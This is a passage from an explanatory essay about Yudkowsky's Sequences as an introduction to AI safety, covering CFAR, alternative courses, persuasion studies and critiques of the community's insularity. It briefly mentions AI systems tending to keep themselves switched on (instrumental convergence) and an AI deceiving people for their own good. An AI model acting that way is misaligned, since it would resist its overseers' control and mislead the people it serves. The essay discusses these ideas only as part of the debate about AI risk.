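Four people, including Julia Galef and Anna Salamon, founded CFAR in 2012 as a spin-off from MIRI to teach in person the kind of reasoning the essays describe. It had run about 60 workshops by early 2020. In 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk from AI. With MIRI it also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, four-day workshops for mathematicians and programmers who might be interested in the problem but were not yet working on it.

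Sixty workshops could reach only a tiny fraction of HPMOR's readers, but Habryka thought the introductory workshops had helped in three ways. They spread common standards of argument through the community, as the Sequences had done on LessWrong. They made some participants, many of whom already worked on catastrophic risks, noticeably better at their jobs. They also turned people who had only been reading along into members of the community with close friends in the field. A reader who believes that AI is dangerous may not know anyone who works on the problem, but after several days at a workshop he probably will.

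Habryka doubted that this would last. He recommended $150,000 for CFAR in 2019, but noted that all of its founding staff and many other early employees had left or reduced their role. After speaking to Salamon, he was unsure how far this applied to her. He also thought the newer staff cared more about personal productivity than about finding out what is true. The early instructors had conveyed much of what he valued through informal conversation outside the classes, and a new team could not easily reproduce that from the teaching materials. CFAR began offering a revised programme in 2025.

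### Rival introductions

The essays were nearly the only introduction to AI risk until 2014, when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, one of the first contributors to Overcoming Bias. The book set out the whole case for AI risk in one volume, which Yudkowsky had never done on the blog. In January 2015 Tim Urban retold much of the book's argument in an illustrated two-part essay on his popular website Wait But Why. Readers could now learn the main argument in an evening, without also reading about Bayes' theorem or quantum physics.

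LessWrong was declining at the time. According to a history of the site on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fan fiction around 2013. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, moved most of his work to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Posts became fewer and worse, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. Some younger members found LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, which they had read for months or years before they noticed the link between the two.

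LessWrong was fading until a full-time team relaunched it with new software in late 2017. If the decline had continued, the newer introductions might have replaced the essays completely. The people who maintain the site say on LessWrong that their main motivation is to make powerful AI turn out well. They kept the Sequences as the site's core text, and paid staff have presented the essays to newcomers ever since, which is unusual for old blog posts.

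Other routes into AI safety continued to appear. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a long profile of AI risk in 2017, with advice on jobs, and replaced it in 2022. By 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund was paying $39,000 to Robert Miles, who made videos explaining alignment. They drew about 20,000 views each on his own YouTube channel and often more than 100,000 on the larger channel Computerphile. The fund also gave $25,000 to AI Safety Camp, where beginners worked on research projects online for several weeks and then met for nine days.

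Structured courses followed in 2021. The best known, AGI Safety Fundamentals, gave small groups weekly readings and a trained discussion leader. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the syllabus, which began with what advanced AI might be like and how its goals could go wrong, then moved on to ways of training and supervising it. The course's organisers in Cambridge later set up BlueDot Impact to run such courses. The courses gave students texts and people to discuss them with, as LessWrong had long done, but ended after a couple of months.

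Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences because arguing directly for his cause had not worked. He later returned to the direct approach with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Their short book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), introduces the case directly and requires no prior training in reasoning.

### Where newcomers are sent in 2026

Because the Sequences are long, LessWrong selected fifty of the essays in 2022 for a shorter version. Yudkowsky's *Sequence Highlights* arranges them in six parts and takes an estimated eight hours to read, compared with about forty for the 2015 ebook. One part is about how people can examine their own thinking, and another is about forming concepts and using words.

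This selection is now the site's usual starting point. In mid-2026 the welcome page still called the full collection the "core background text" and offered the Highlights to readers who wanted a quick introduction. It listed Alexander's essays and HPMOR as further reading. LessWrong's *How can we think better on purpose?* recommends the full collection to all users and suggests starting with the Highlights. *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), where new members introduce themselves, directs them to the same fifty essays.

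Many of the people who receive this advice now come to LessWrong because of AI. One wrote under the welcome page that the chatbot Llama 3.1 had suggested joining, and another found the site while looking into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In the comments on the new-user guide, a reader objected that the guide presents LessWrong as a site about rationality when most of its posts are about AI, and worried that this would confuse new members. The guide tells people who come for AI that they still need to know about the focus on rationality, because it shapes the expectations for everyone who posts.

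Elsewhere, newcomers usually start with AI itself. BlueDot Impact's courses are a common first step, and people who want to do research can apply to mentorship programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with an established researcher for several months. Neither requires applicants to have read the Sequences, though a student who looks up an alignment term may well end up on LessWrong, whose staff recommend the essays.

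## Whether newcomers should start with these essays

People in AI safety disagree about whether a newcomer should still begin with the Sequences. They debated this at length on the EA Forum, under the post *Read The Sequences*. Its author, Quadratic Reciprocity, had noticed that people who joined effective altruism through university groups often dismissed LessWrong's classic essays as weird or unimportant, and considered this "a pretty big mistake". One commenter thought nothing else was nearly as good for someone who wanted to work on alignment. Another looked through the list of sequences, couldn't find one about AI risk, and recommended half a dozen newer texts.

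### Learning to think before learning about AI

Quadratic Reciprocity wrote very little about AI and recommended the essays for the habits of thought they teach. While leading discussions on an introductory course in effective altruism, Quadratic Reciprocity sometimes heard a completely new objection and immediately thought of a convincing-sounding answer. This felt rational, but Yudkowsky's essays on motivated reasoning gave Quadratic Reciprocity a reason to distrust those quick answers. His essays on letting go of false beliefs had also helped with doubts about religion.

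People who take up AI safety could have the same problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, once estimated that only about fifty people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't consider clearly flawed. Quadratic Reciprocity expected many people to dispute Shah's standard, but thought that in most fields far more people can repeat the arguments than could have come up with them. In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky suggests examining a familiar idea as if it had just occurred to you. On this view, someone who learns about AI risk from a good summary knows the conclusions but may not know how to respond when the situation changes or a critic raises something the summary left out.

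The commenter who most wanted alignment researchers to read the essays had a practical reason. Conversations about alignment with people who had arrived in the previous five years mostly consisted of summarising posts from the Sequences, which had become "pretty annoying". The commenter admitted that some articles explained single points better, but said that nothing else was "textbook shaped".

A second defender disliked most of the shorter introductions, apart from Ngo's, because they gave readers "very little opportunity to test or build on their beliefs". This seems unfair at least to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. A reader who doubts one premise can change its probability and see how the conclusion changes. But the report doesn't teach readers how to choose the probabilities, and the defender thought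 the Sequences did.

This argument is strongest if alignment has no settled methods. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by TsviBT, a researcher who spent about ten years on the problem, calls the field "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution. In the comments, TsviBT compares the task to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and the more mathematical work is like early mathematics, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time.

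If that is right, a newcomer can't just study the known methods. TsviBT recommends inventing complete proposals for a safe AI and then looking for the fundamental reason each one fails, at least five times before doing much else. "You cannot read the understanding that you need," TsviBT writes, so the reading list is short. It consists mostly of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, such as his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and doesn't include the Sequences as a whole. Someone can therefore agree that newcomers must learn to think for themselves without sending them to forty hours of essays. TsviBT also warns that the advice comes without evidence and isn't for people who mainly want a job.

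*(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* (2022), by a former data scientist with about 75 hours' experience of the field, gives more moderate advice. The author worried mainly that the many people entering the field would learn skills that do nothing to solve the problem, perhaps because they chose projects that suited their existing abilities. Reading the Sequences was meant to guard against this. But the author suggested reading them alongside other work, such as studying machine learning, and called the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses the best place to start.

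### Starting with AI itself

The commenter on *Read The Sequences* who couldn't find a sequence on AI risk got a reply from the one who had praised the essays as textbook-shaped. That commenter called AI risk the essays' second most central theme and named eight essays that seemed crucial. These included *Belief in Intelligence*, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, *Value is Fragile* and *That Alien Message*, a story in which humans discover that their world is a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings, and outwit them. The commenter also said it was hard to read more than two or three of the later essays without reaching one about alignment.

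So the material exists, but a beginner would have to pick it out of more than three hundred posts. The sceptical commenter preferred texts that deal with AI directly, including Carlsmith's report, Ngo's write-ups, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and some of Holden Karnofsky's writing. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Cotra studied AI risk. The commenter also suggested two technical papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The first uses a cleaning robot to introduce problems that engineers could start working on, such as how to stop it from knocking over a vase to clean faster.

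All of these texts were written after deep learning became the dominant approach in the field, and they are much shorter than the Sequences. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* page is for people who already accept that AI is a risk and want to learn more. It lists Ngo's paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with a reading time of 39 minutes. The 2015 ebook of the Sequences takes about sixty times as long. The page also lists a short course from Google DeepMind's alignment team and a review of technical safety research in 2025, but none of the essays in the Sequences.

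A newcomer to the EA Forum discussion objected to the Sequences' length. If a Marxist told you to read all three volumes of *Capital* before deciding whether Marxism was interesting, the newcomer argued, you could reasonably ask for something shorter first. Other members suggested Karnofsky's *The Bayesian Mindset*, which takes about half an hour to read, and *The Scout Mindset*, a book by CFAR co-founder Julia Galef.

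Someone else worried that the Sequences pass on a "packaged worldview" and preferred to send people to Yudkowsky's sources and other books on the same subjects. These included a probability textbook, Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and *Superforecasting*, to be read while making a hundred forecasts and keeping score. The defender of the essays replied that these books covered less than half of what the Sequences do, with almost nothing on evolution, ethics or AI. The Sequences' breadth made another reader more sceptical, since nobody could be an expert on so many subjects. Quadratic Reciprocity had read most of the suggested books and still felt that an hour with the Sequences taught more, but admitted that friends who knew a lot of philosophy and economics had found many of the ideas familiar.

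One reader had a more personal difficulty. They had read the essays almost twice, and enjoyed them the first time because Yudkowsky was optimistic when he wrote them. By the second time, he had published a post that treated human extinction as nearly certain. The reader wondered what someone who studied Yudkowsky's work for years could hope to add if Yudkowsky himself had no idea where to look for a solution. Another member answered that he wrote the essays so that some readers would have ideas he didn't. That may well be true, but a beginner who looks him up today will soon find his pessimism.

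Career guides tend to put practical skills first. *AGI safety career advice* recommends that most people who have decided on alignment research but don't already work in machine learning focus on learning to run experiments. They can pick up many of the field's concepts as they go, especially in engineering jobs. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests BlueDot's technical alignment course as a starting point. These guides and TsviBT largely advise different people. An engineer who tests language models can learn from results within days. Someone trying to work out what a safe superintelligence would be has no experiment to run, so the case for training in careful thought is much stronger for that person.

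### Yudkowsky's own list of mistakes

Some of the best criticism of the essays comes from Yudkowsky himself. In his preface to MIRI's 2015 ebook, he ranked five mistakes he had made in writing them. The largest was teaching the theory of good thinking without realising that the hard part was working out how to practise it. The second was using big, abstract problems as examples, which made the first mistake worse because people find it harder to practise on things far from their own lives. He also thought he had written too much about belief and too little about action.

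His fourth mistake was poor organisation, which the new order of the essays partly fixed. His fifth was openly calling ideas stupid when he thought they were. He still thought that ridicule could sometimes wake people up, but he had become more worried about building communities in which everyone expects "open mockery and contempt" for outsiders' views. He believed that by 2015 his readers had mostly avoided this.

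The first two mistakes are serious for anyone using the essays as an introduction to AI risk. Someone convinced by *Value is Fragile* has no results to check that belief against, whereas a person who makes a hundred forecasts about the coming year will know by the end of it how many were right. The defender complained that shorter reports gave readers little chance to test their beliefs. Much the same complaint could be made about the Sequences, and Yudkowsky more or less made it himself.

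Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that reading through his "massive brain-dump" of problems in philosophy and science had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably, and that five years later it still seemed "better than nothing". Newcomers can now choose courses and recent reports instead, so this is no longer a strong reason to start with the essays.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

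Most of this argument relies on people's memories of what helped them. Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to collect better evidence in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), though they didn't test the Sequences. They approached randomly chosen researchers who had papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

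The table gives the resulting order for each question, with an equals sign for a tie.

| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3= | 2= | 3 |
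| John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6= | not given | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are all AI researchers. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. The Sequences would probably have done badly with this audience, since Yudkowsky argues mostly from philosophy and thought experiments and had no standing as a machine-learning researcher.

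The study also weakens the EA Forum sceptic's case for recommending Cotra and Carlsmith instead of the Sequences, because both came near the bottom. Gates and Burns thought both pieces were great and knew that many effective altruists liked them. They concluded that texts popular in their own community might not work well for machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith's low position may not reflect the quality of his full report, because participants saw only the first 37 minutes of a talk.

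With so few participants, the exact order means little. When Gates and Burns posted the study on LessWrong, several commenters doubted that it had measured the right thing, because participants rated how much they liked each piece but weren't asked whether it changed their minds. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's winning series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, and guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on as before. Gates's talk is about those subjects throughout and still came second, which suggests that researchers don't reject the topic. However, the participants knew that Gates was running the survey.

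Another commenter suspected that status explained much of the result, since researchers may call an argument insightful when a respected colleague makes it and "speculative" when a stranger does. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status was important, but didn't expect to have the resources to test it.

People in the same discussion disagreed about what an introduction is for. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas that would lead researchers towards the worrying ones over several months. Another was "pretty scared" by this and wanted people to choose arguments because they were true, whether or not they were convincing. A defender of the Sequences could raise a similar objection to the whole study. If the essays are meant to teach people how to judge an argument, their popularity with people who haven't had that training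 is weak evidence of how well they work.

### Whether short introductions change minds

Later studies did examine changes of mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts very rapid progress in AI. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

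Participants found Russell the most convincing, but none of the readings clearly changed their beliefs. Since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a long report and even weaker evidence about the effect of the Sequences.

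Field found that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard of it and knew nothing more. The term means that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were slightly less likely to think that others overstated the risk (correlation −0.23). Field took this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and recommended explaining the concepts first. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

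Readers outside the field seem easier to persuade. In a test on Scott Alexander's blog, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), readers' concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale after they read an essay on the subject. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which 100 participants read a three-minute article based on an analogy of Cotra's: a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell which candidates are honest. The analogy comes from one of the pieces that machine-learning researchers had liked least, but after reading the article, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

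AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared several arguments for AI risk. Arguments that ordinary human processes could get out of hand raised people's estimates of the danger most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, the type Yudkowsky mainly makes in the Sequences, came second, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. On average, readers found none of the arguments very compelling.

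*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a longer introduction. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

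People who knew only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 in this group raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the possibility that a language model trained on human writing would be easier to align. Ten people are too few to show much, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Soares was also the speaker as well as one of the researchers.

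Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity. Someone who recommends the Sequences might worry that newcomers became surer of a difficult conclusion after about an hour and may not be able to defend it. To find out whether the essays prepare them better, researchers would have to give the essays to some newcomers and a shorter text to others, then test how both groups handle an unfamiliar objection. Nobody seems to have tried this. Few volunteers would read the whole collection, but the Highlights might be short enough.

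## The view that the essays bind readers into a closed community

Critics outside AI safety, mostly social scientists and journalists, worry more about what happens to people who join the community around the Sequences than about whether the essays are a good textbook. They think the essays, HPMOR and the works usually recommended with them function as a creed. In their view, newcomers learn the jargon and whose opinions to trust, and come to rank possible extinction above the harm AI already does. Few of these critics discuss individual essays, so most of their evidence bears on the Sequences only indirectly.

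### A study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues wrote an often-cited study of this kind, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An "epistemic culture" is roughly the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. To learn how people in AI safety built their community and keep it going, the researchers looked at web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

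They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe an imaginary computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and chooses a career based on what people say there. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the student's friends, career advice and research all come from mostly the same people.

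Ahmed explained why she began the study in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, was putting large sums into the field. Some computer-science professors used his fund's grants to buy time off teaching and didn't look into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed had also met people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Their comments support the claim that social ties keep people in the community, but count against the comparison with a creed, since these people felt free to disagree.

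The study describes one community without comparing it with others, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other small fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to look in any depth at AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with current harms such as discrimination. Ahmed later interviewed members of the community, and a notice from UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk on her preliminary findings. When someone shared the original paper on LessWrong, it received three comments. Two were about its readability, and the third was from the person who had posted it, explaining that they hadn't written it.

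*From paperclips to bombs*, a LessWrong post on the history of arguments about AI risk, reports survey figures suggesting that the site's members are fairly similar. More than half worked in computing, 67% were atheists, and 64% accepted consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The post also describes the moderators' review of first contributions as gatekeeping, though of a kind that keeps out careless writing. Members then vote on posts, and established members' votes count for more. This can reward good arguments, but it also gives people who already share the site's outlook more say over what newcomers see.

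### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres treat rationalism as one of seven related ideologies. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds with technology
- Extropianism, an optimistic version of transhumanism from the 1990s
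- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent machines will transform history
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe
- rationalism, in the LessWrong sense
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements led the AI industry to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task. They trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They believe that the racism and contempt for disabled people found in eugenics persist among those building AGI. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.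 They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can work out safety procedures for those.

Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. DeepMind's founders were interested in superintelligence before Google saw money in it, and Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding. Torres also thinks that outsiders misunderstand the term "existential risk". People who use it often count the loss of a great technological future as a catastrophe, and count any suitable descendants as "humanity", so they could say that humanity had survived even if *Homo sapiens* had disappeared.

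Good evidence supports the historical links. The 2006 notice announcing Overcoming Bias was headed "Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases", and MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. *Value is Fragile* also fits part of what Torres says about "humanity", since Yudkowsky judges the future in that essay by whether it keeps human values, not by whether it contains our species.

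The same essay makes it hard to accept the stronger claims. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, said in the interview that for these people "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". That description doesn't fit an essay written to defend human values. The link to eugenics is also a weak description of what readers learn. LessWrong's survey did ask members for their IQ, which shows some interest in ranking people by intelligence. But Yudkowsky stresses how little people differ when he pictures humanity as one small dot among possible minds.

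Torres accepts that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or have never heard of them, so the history doesn't show what any particular person believes. The contributors to the special issue also reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers had called some of the work too negative or too general. That doesn't refute the argument that the community is insular, but it means that friendly colleagues reviewed it.

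### Which harms count as safety

The claim about priorities is easier to test. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

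Much of this gap comes from how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They allowed each paper only one main focus. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as work on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper on racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, however much its author cared about safety. Most of these papers also appeared at mainstream conferences, so their authors may never have read LessWrong. Still, eight papers is strikingly few, since a system that is dangerous in general could be more dangerous for some groups than for others.

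Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to the history of eugenics. Both philosophers take catastrophic risk seriously, but they argue that AI safety should include all work meant to reduce harm from AI. They object that researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal because of where the field's boundaries happen to lie. A defender of the essays could answer that extinction would be far worse than any of these harms. That may justify spending more on preventing extinction, but only if extinction is probable enough and the work is likely to help. It doesn't justify leaving the other harms out of AI safety.

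### Whether rational people would agree

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more philosophical criticism in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue that much thinking about alignment, especially in the LessWrong tradition, depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually settle on the same beliefs and values.

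Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of convergence to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's assumption got other geometries that were just as consistent, and Leibo and colleagues think researchers can likewise build a theory of AI safety without assuming convergence. Their main example of the axiom is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, before he wrote the Sequences. He proposed that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". On this view, present disagreements look like mistakes that better thinking would remove.

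Leibo and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting this. Deep disagreements persist even among well-educated people with plenty of time to think. Communities also differ over what makes an argument good, since some rely on experiments and others on scripture or the judgement of elders. Anyone who tries to put a single vision into practice may end up coercing people who don't share it. Even the goal of preventing human extinction becomes controversial once someone has to decide what to give up for it and who should give it up. They think societies hold together because courts, legislatures and customs let people live with their disagreements. They would therefore spread power over AI among many institutions and let communities set different rules for the systems they use. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support.

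This criticism fits some of Yudkowsky's work better than the rest. In the Sequences, he denies that intelligence alone produces agreement on values. Under his 2004 proposal, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. But he hoped those wishes would agree enough to guide a superintelligence, and Leibo and colleagues are right that this is a large assumption.

On questions of fact, the probability theory in the essays gives a more limited reason to expect agreement. Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability for a claim and another with 50%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true. They move to about 9% and 91%. After three independent pieces of equally strong evidence, they are at 91% and 99.9%. They converge because they accept the same likelihood ratios and keep getting new evidence. Neither condition is guaranteed in a dispute about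 a future superintelligence, and it isn't clear what would count as evidence in a dispute about values.

Leibo and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they decline to assume convergence on any question, including factual ones, though they later accept that better information can settle some disagreements. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a compromise in which every AI system must be accurate, honest, competent and predictable, because people need these things for almost any goal. Communities could differ beyond that minimum. Under this scheme, an AI couldn't deceive people for their own good, even if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve.

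For newcomers, the most important part of the criticism is that Yudkowsky says little about how people with lasting conflicts of interest can bargain or share power. He discusses party politics mainly as a source of bias. A reader who knows only the Sequences has more explanations for why an opponent might be mistaken than for why both sides might be reasonable.

### Criticism in the press and in books

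Journalists paid more attention to the rationalist community as its members gained influence over AI. Some coverage dealt with violent or abusive splinter groups, and some with strange ideas. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that scholars have linked LessWrong to "implicitly religious" thought experiments such as Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 post about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and rejected the argument, so it is poor evidence of what members believe.

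Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more moderately that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual world, escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Outside checking is supposed to be one of those strengths. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded this small pilot alone, and he says independent verification is limited in mainstream AI research too.

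The science writer Adam Becker makes a longer case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the billionaires who want to settle space share a belief in salvation through technology that the science doesn't support. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom from AI and people who promote it both exaggerate what the technology can do. That objection is much weaker now, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures and broken into well-defended computer networks. These results leave little doubt about the systems' power, but they don't show that AI will cause extinction.

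In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* (2026), Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, calls the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism "absurd and nonsensical". It gives him pause that so many people who fear AI come from these groups. But he admits that he has no expertise in AI, and says that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't mean AI is fine.

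### Replies from the community's side

Members can reply that every field has jargon and shared reading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of any discipline affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which ideas they take seriously. LessWrong similarly compares its shared ideas to calculus at a mathematics conference, but the comparison is only partly fair. Much of LessWrong's vocabulary comes from one man's blog, whereas a student who distrusts one calculus textbook can learn the same material from hundreds of others.

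The people involved also disagree more than the word "creed" suggests. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found "various and contested" ambitions. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether AI takeoff would be sudden is an older example.

Yudkowsky himself warned of this danger in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007). He argues that any group with an unusual goal, even one with good intentions and true beliefs, will drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly resist, much as a house warms up in summer when someone turns off the air conditioning. *Guardians of Ayn Rand* applies this argument to a movement that praised reason and independent judgement yet expelled people who disagreed with its founder. The obvious comparison is with a group of rationalists who admire one writer.

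*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* explains how a group can become more extreme even if nobody in it changes their mind. When something goes wrong, the moderate members are the first to leave. Those who remain are more committed on average, and the next doubter has fewer allies. Yudkowsky advises groups to be wary of expelling articulate critics, because their presence makes milder disagreement seem normal. This advice is relevant to LessWrong's moderators because they screen newcomers' first posts.

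These essays show that Yudkowsky didn't set out to demand obedience, and they give readers good arguments for challenging him, but they don't show that readers actually challenge him. People can also treat having read about cults as proof that they aren't in one, which is the kind of mistake Hanson complained about in 2006.

The last reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Even if Gebru and Torres were right about every historical link, a critic would still have to find a mistake in the argument for AI risk. The fear of powerful machines is also much older than the Sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of the "catastrophe" of machine dominance.

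Where a belief came from matters to someone who relies on other people's judgement, as most newcomers must. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to worry about AI if the danger is real than if it isn't. Agreement among three experts multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 27 if they reached that view independently, but only by three if two of them took it from the first. A newcomer who meets dozens of thoughtful, worried people at a workshop has therefore heard much less independent evidence than it seems if the same essays shaped all their views. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks at universities and at Google before he began warning about extinction, so his concern is probably more independent evidence than that of another reader of the Sequences.

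## How many people came to AI safety through the essays

The more people came to AI safety through Yudkowsky, the less their agreement counts as independent evidence, and the more it matters how well his essays introduce the subject. Nobody seems to have surveyed the whole field to find out how many did. The closest figures come from surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and neither group is the same as the people who work on AI safety.

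### Open Philanthropy's survey

In late 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them working on or interested in longtermist causes such as reducing AI risk. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only. Staff and their advisers mostly chose people they knew and whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, with a preference for those who had got involved recently. Most of the influences respondents described dated from about 2015 to 2018.

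Eli Rose, who ran the survey, measured influence in four ways. Respondents first wrote down anything in their lives that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important. Rose counted how often each influence appeared among these top choices and how many people mentioned it at all. Respondents then saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them and named the three that had helped most.

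Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points. An item got 1 point from each person it had helped slightly, 3 from each it had helped, and 10 from each it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale for hindering people. A book that helped one person a lot therefore scored as highly as one that slightly helped ten.

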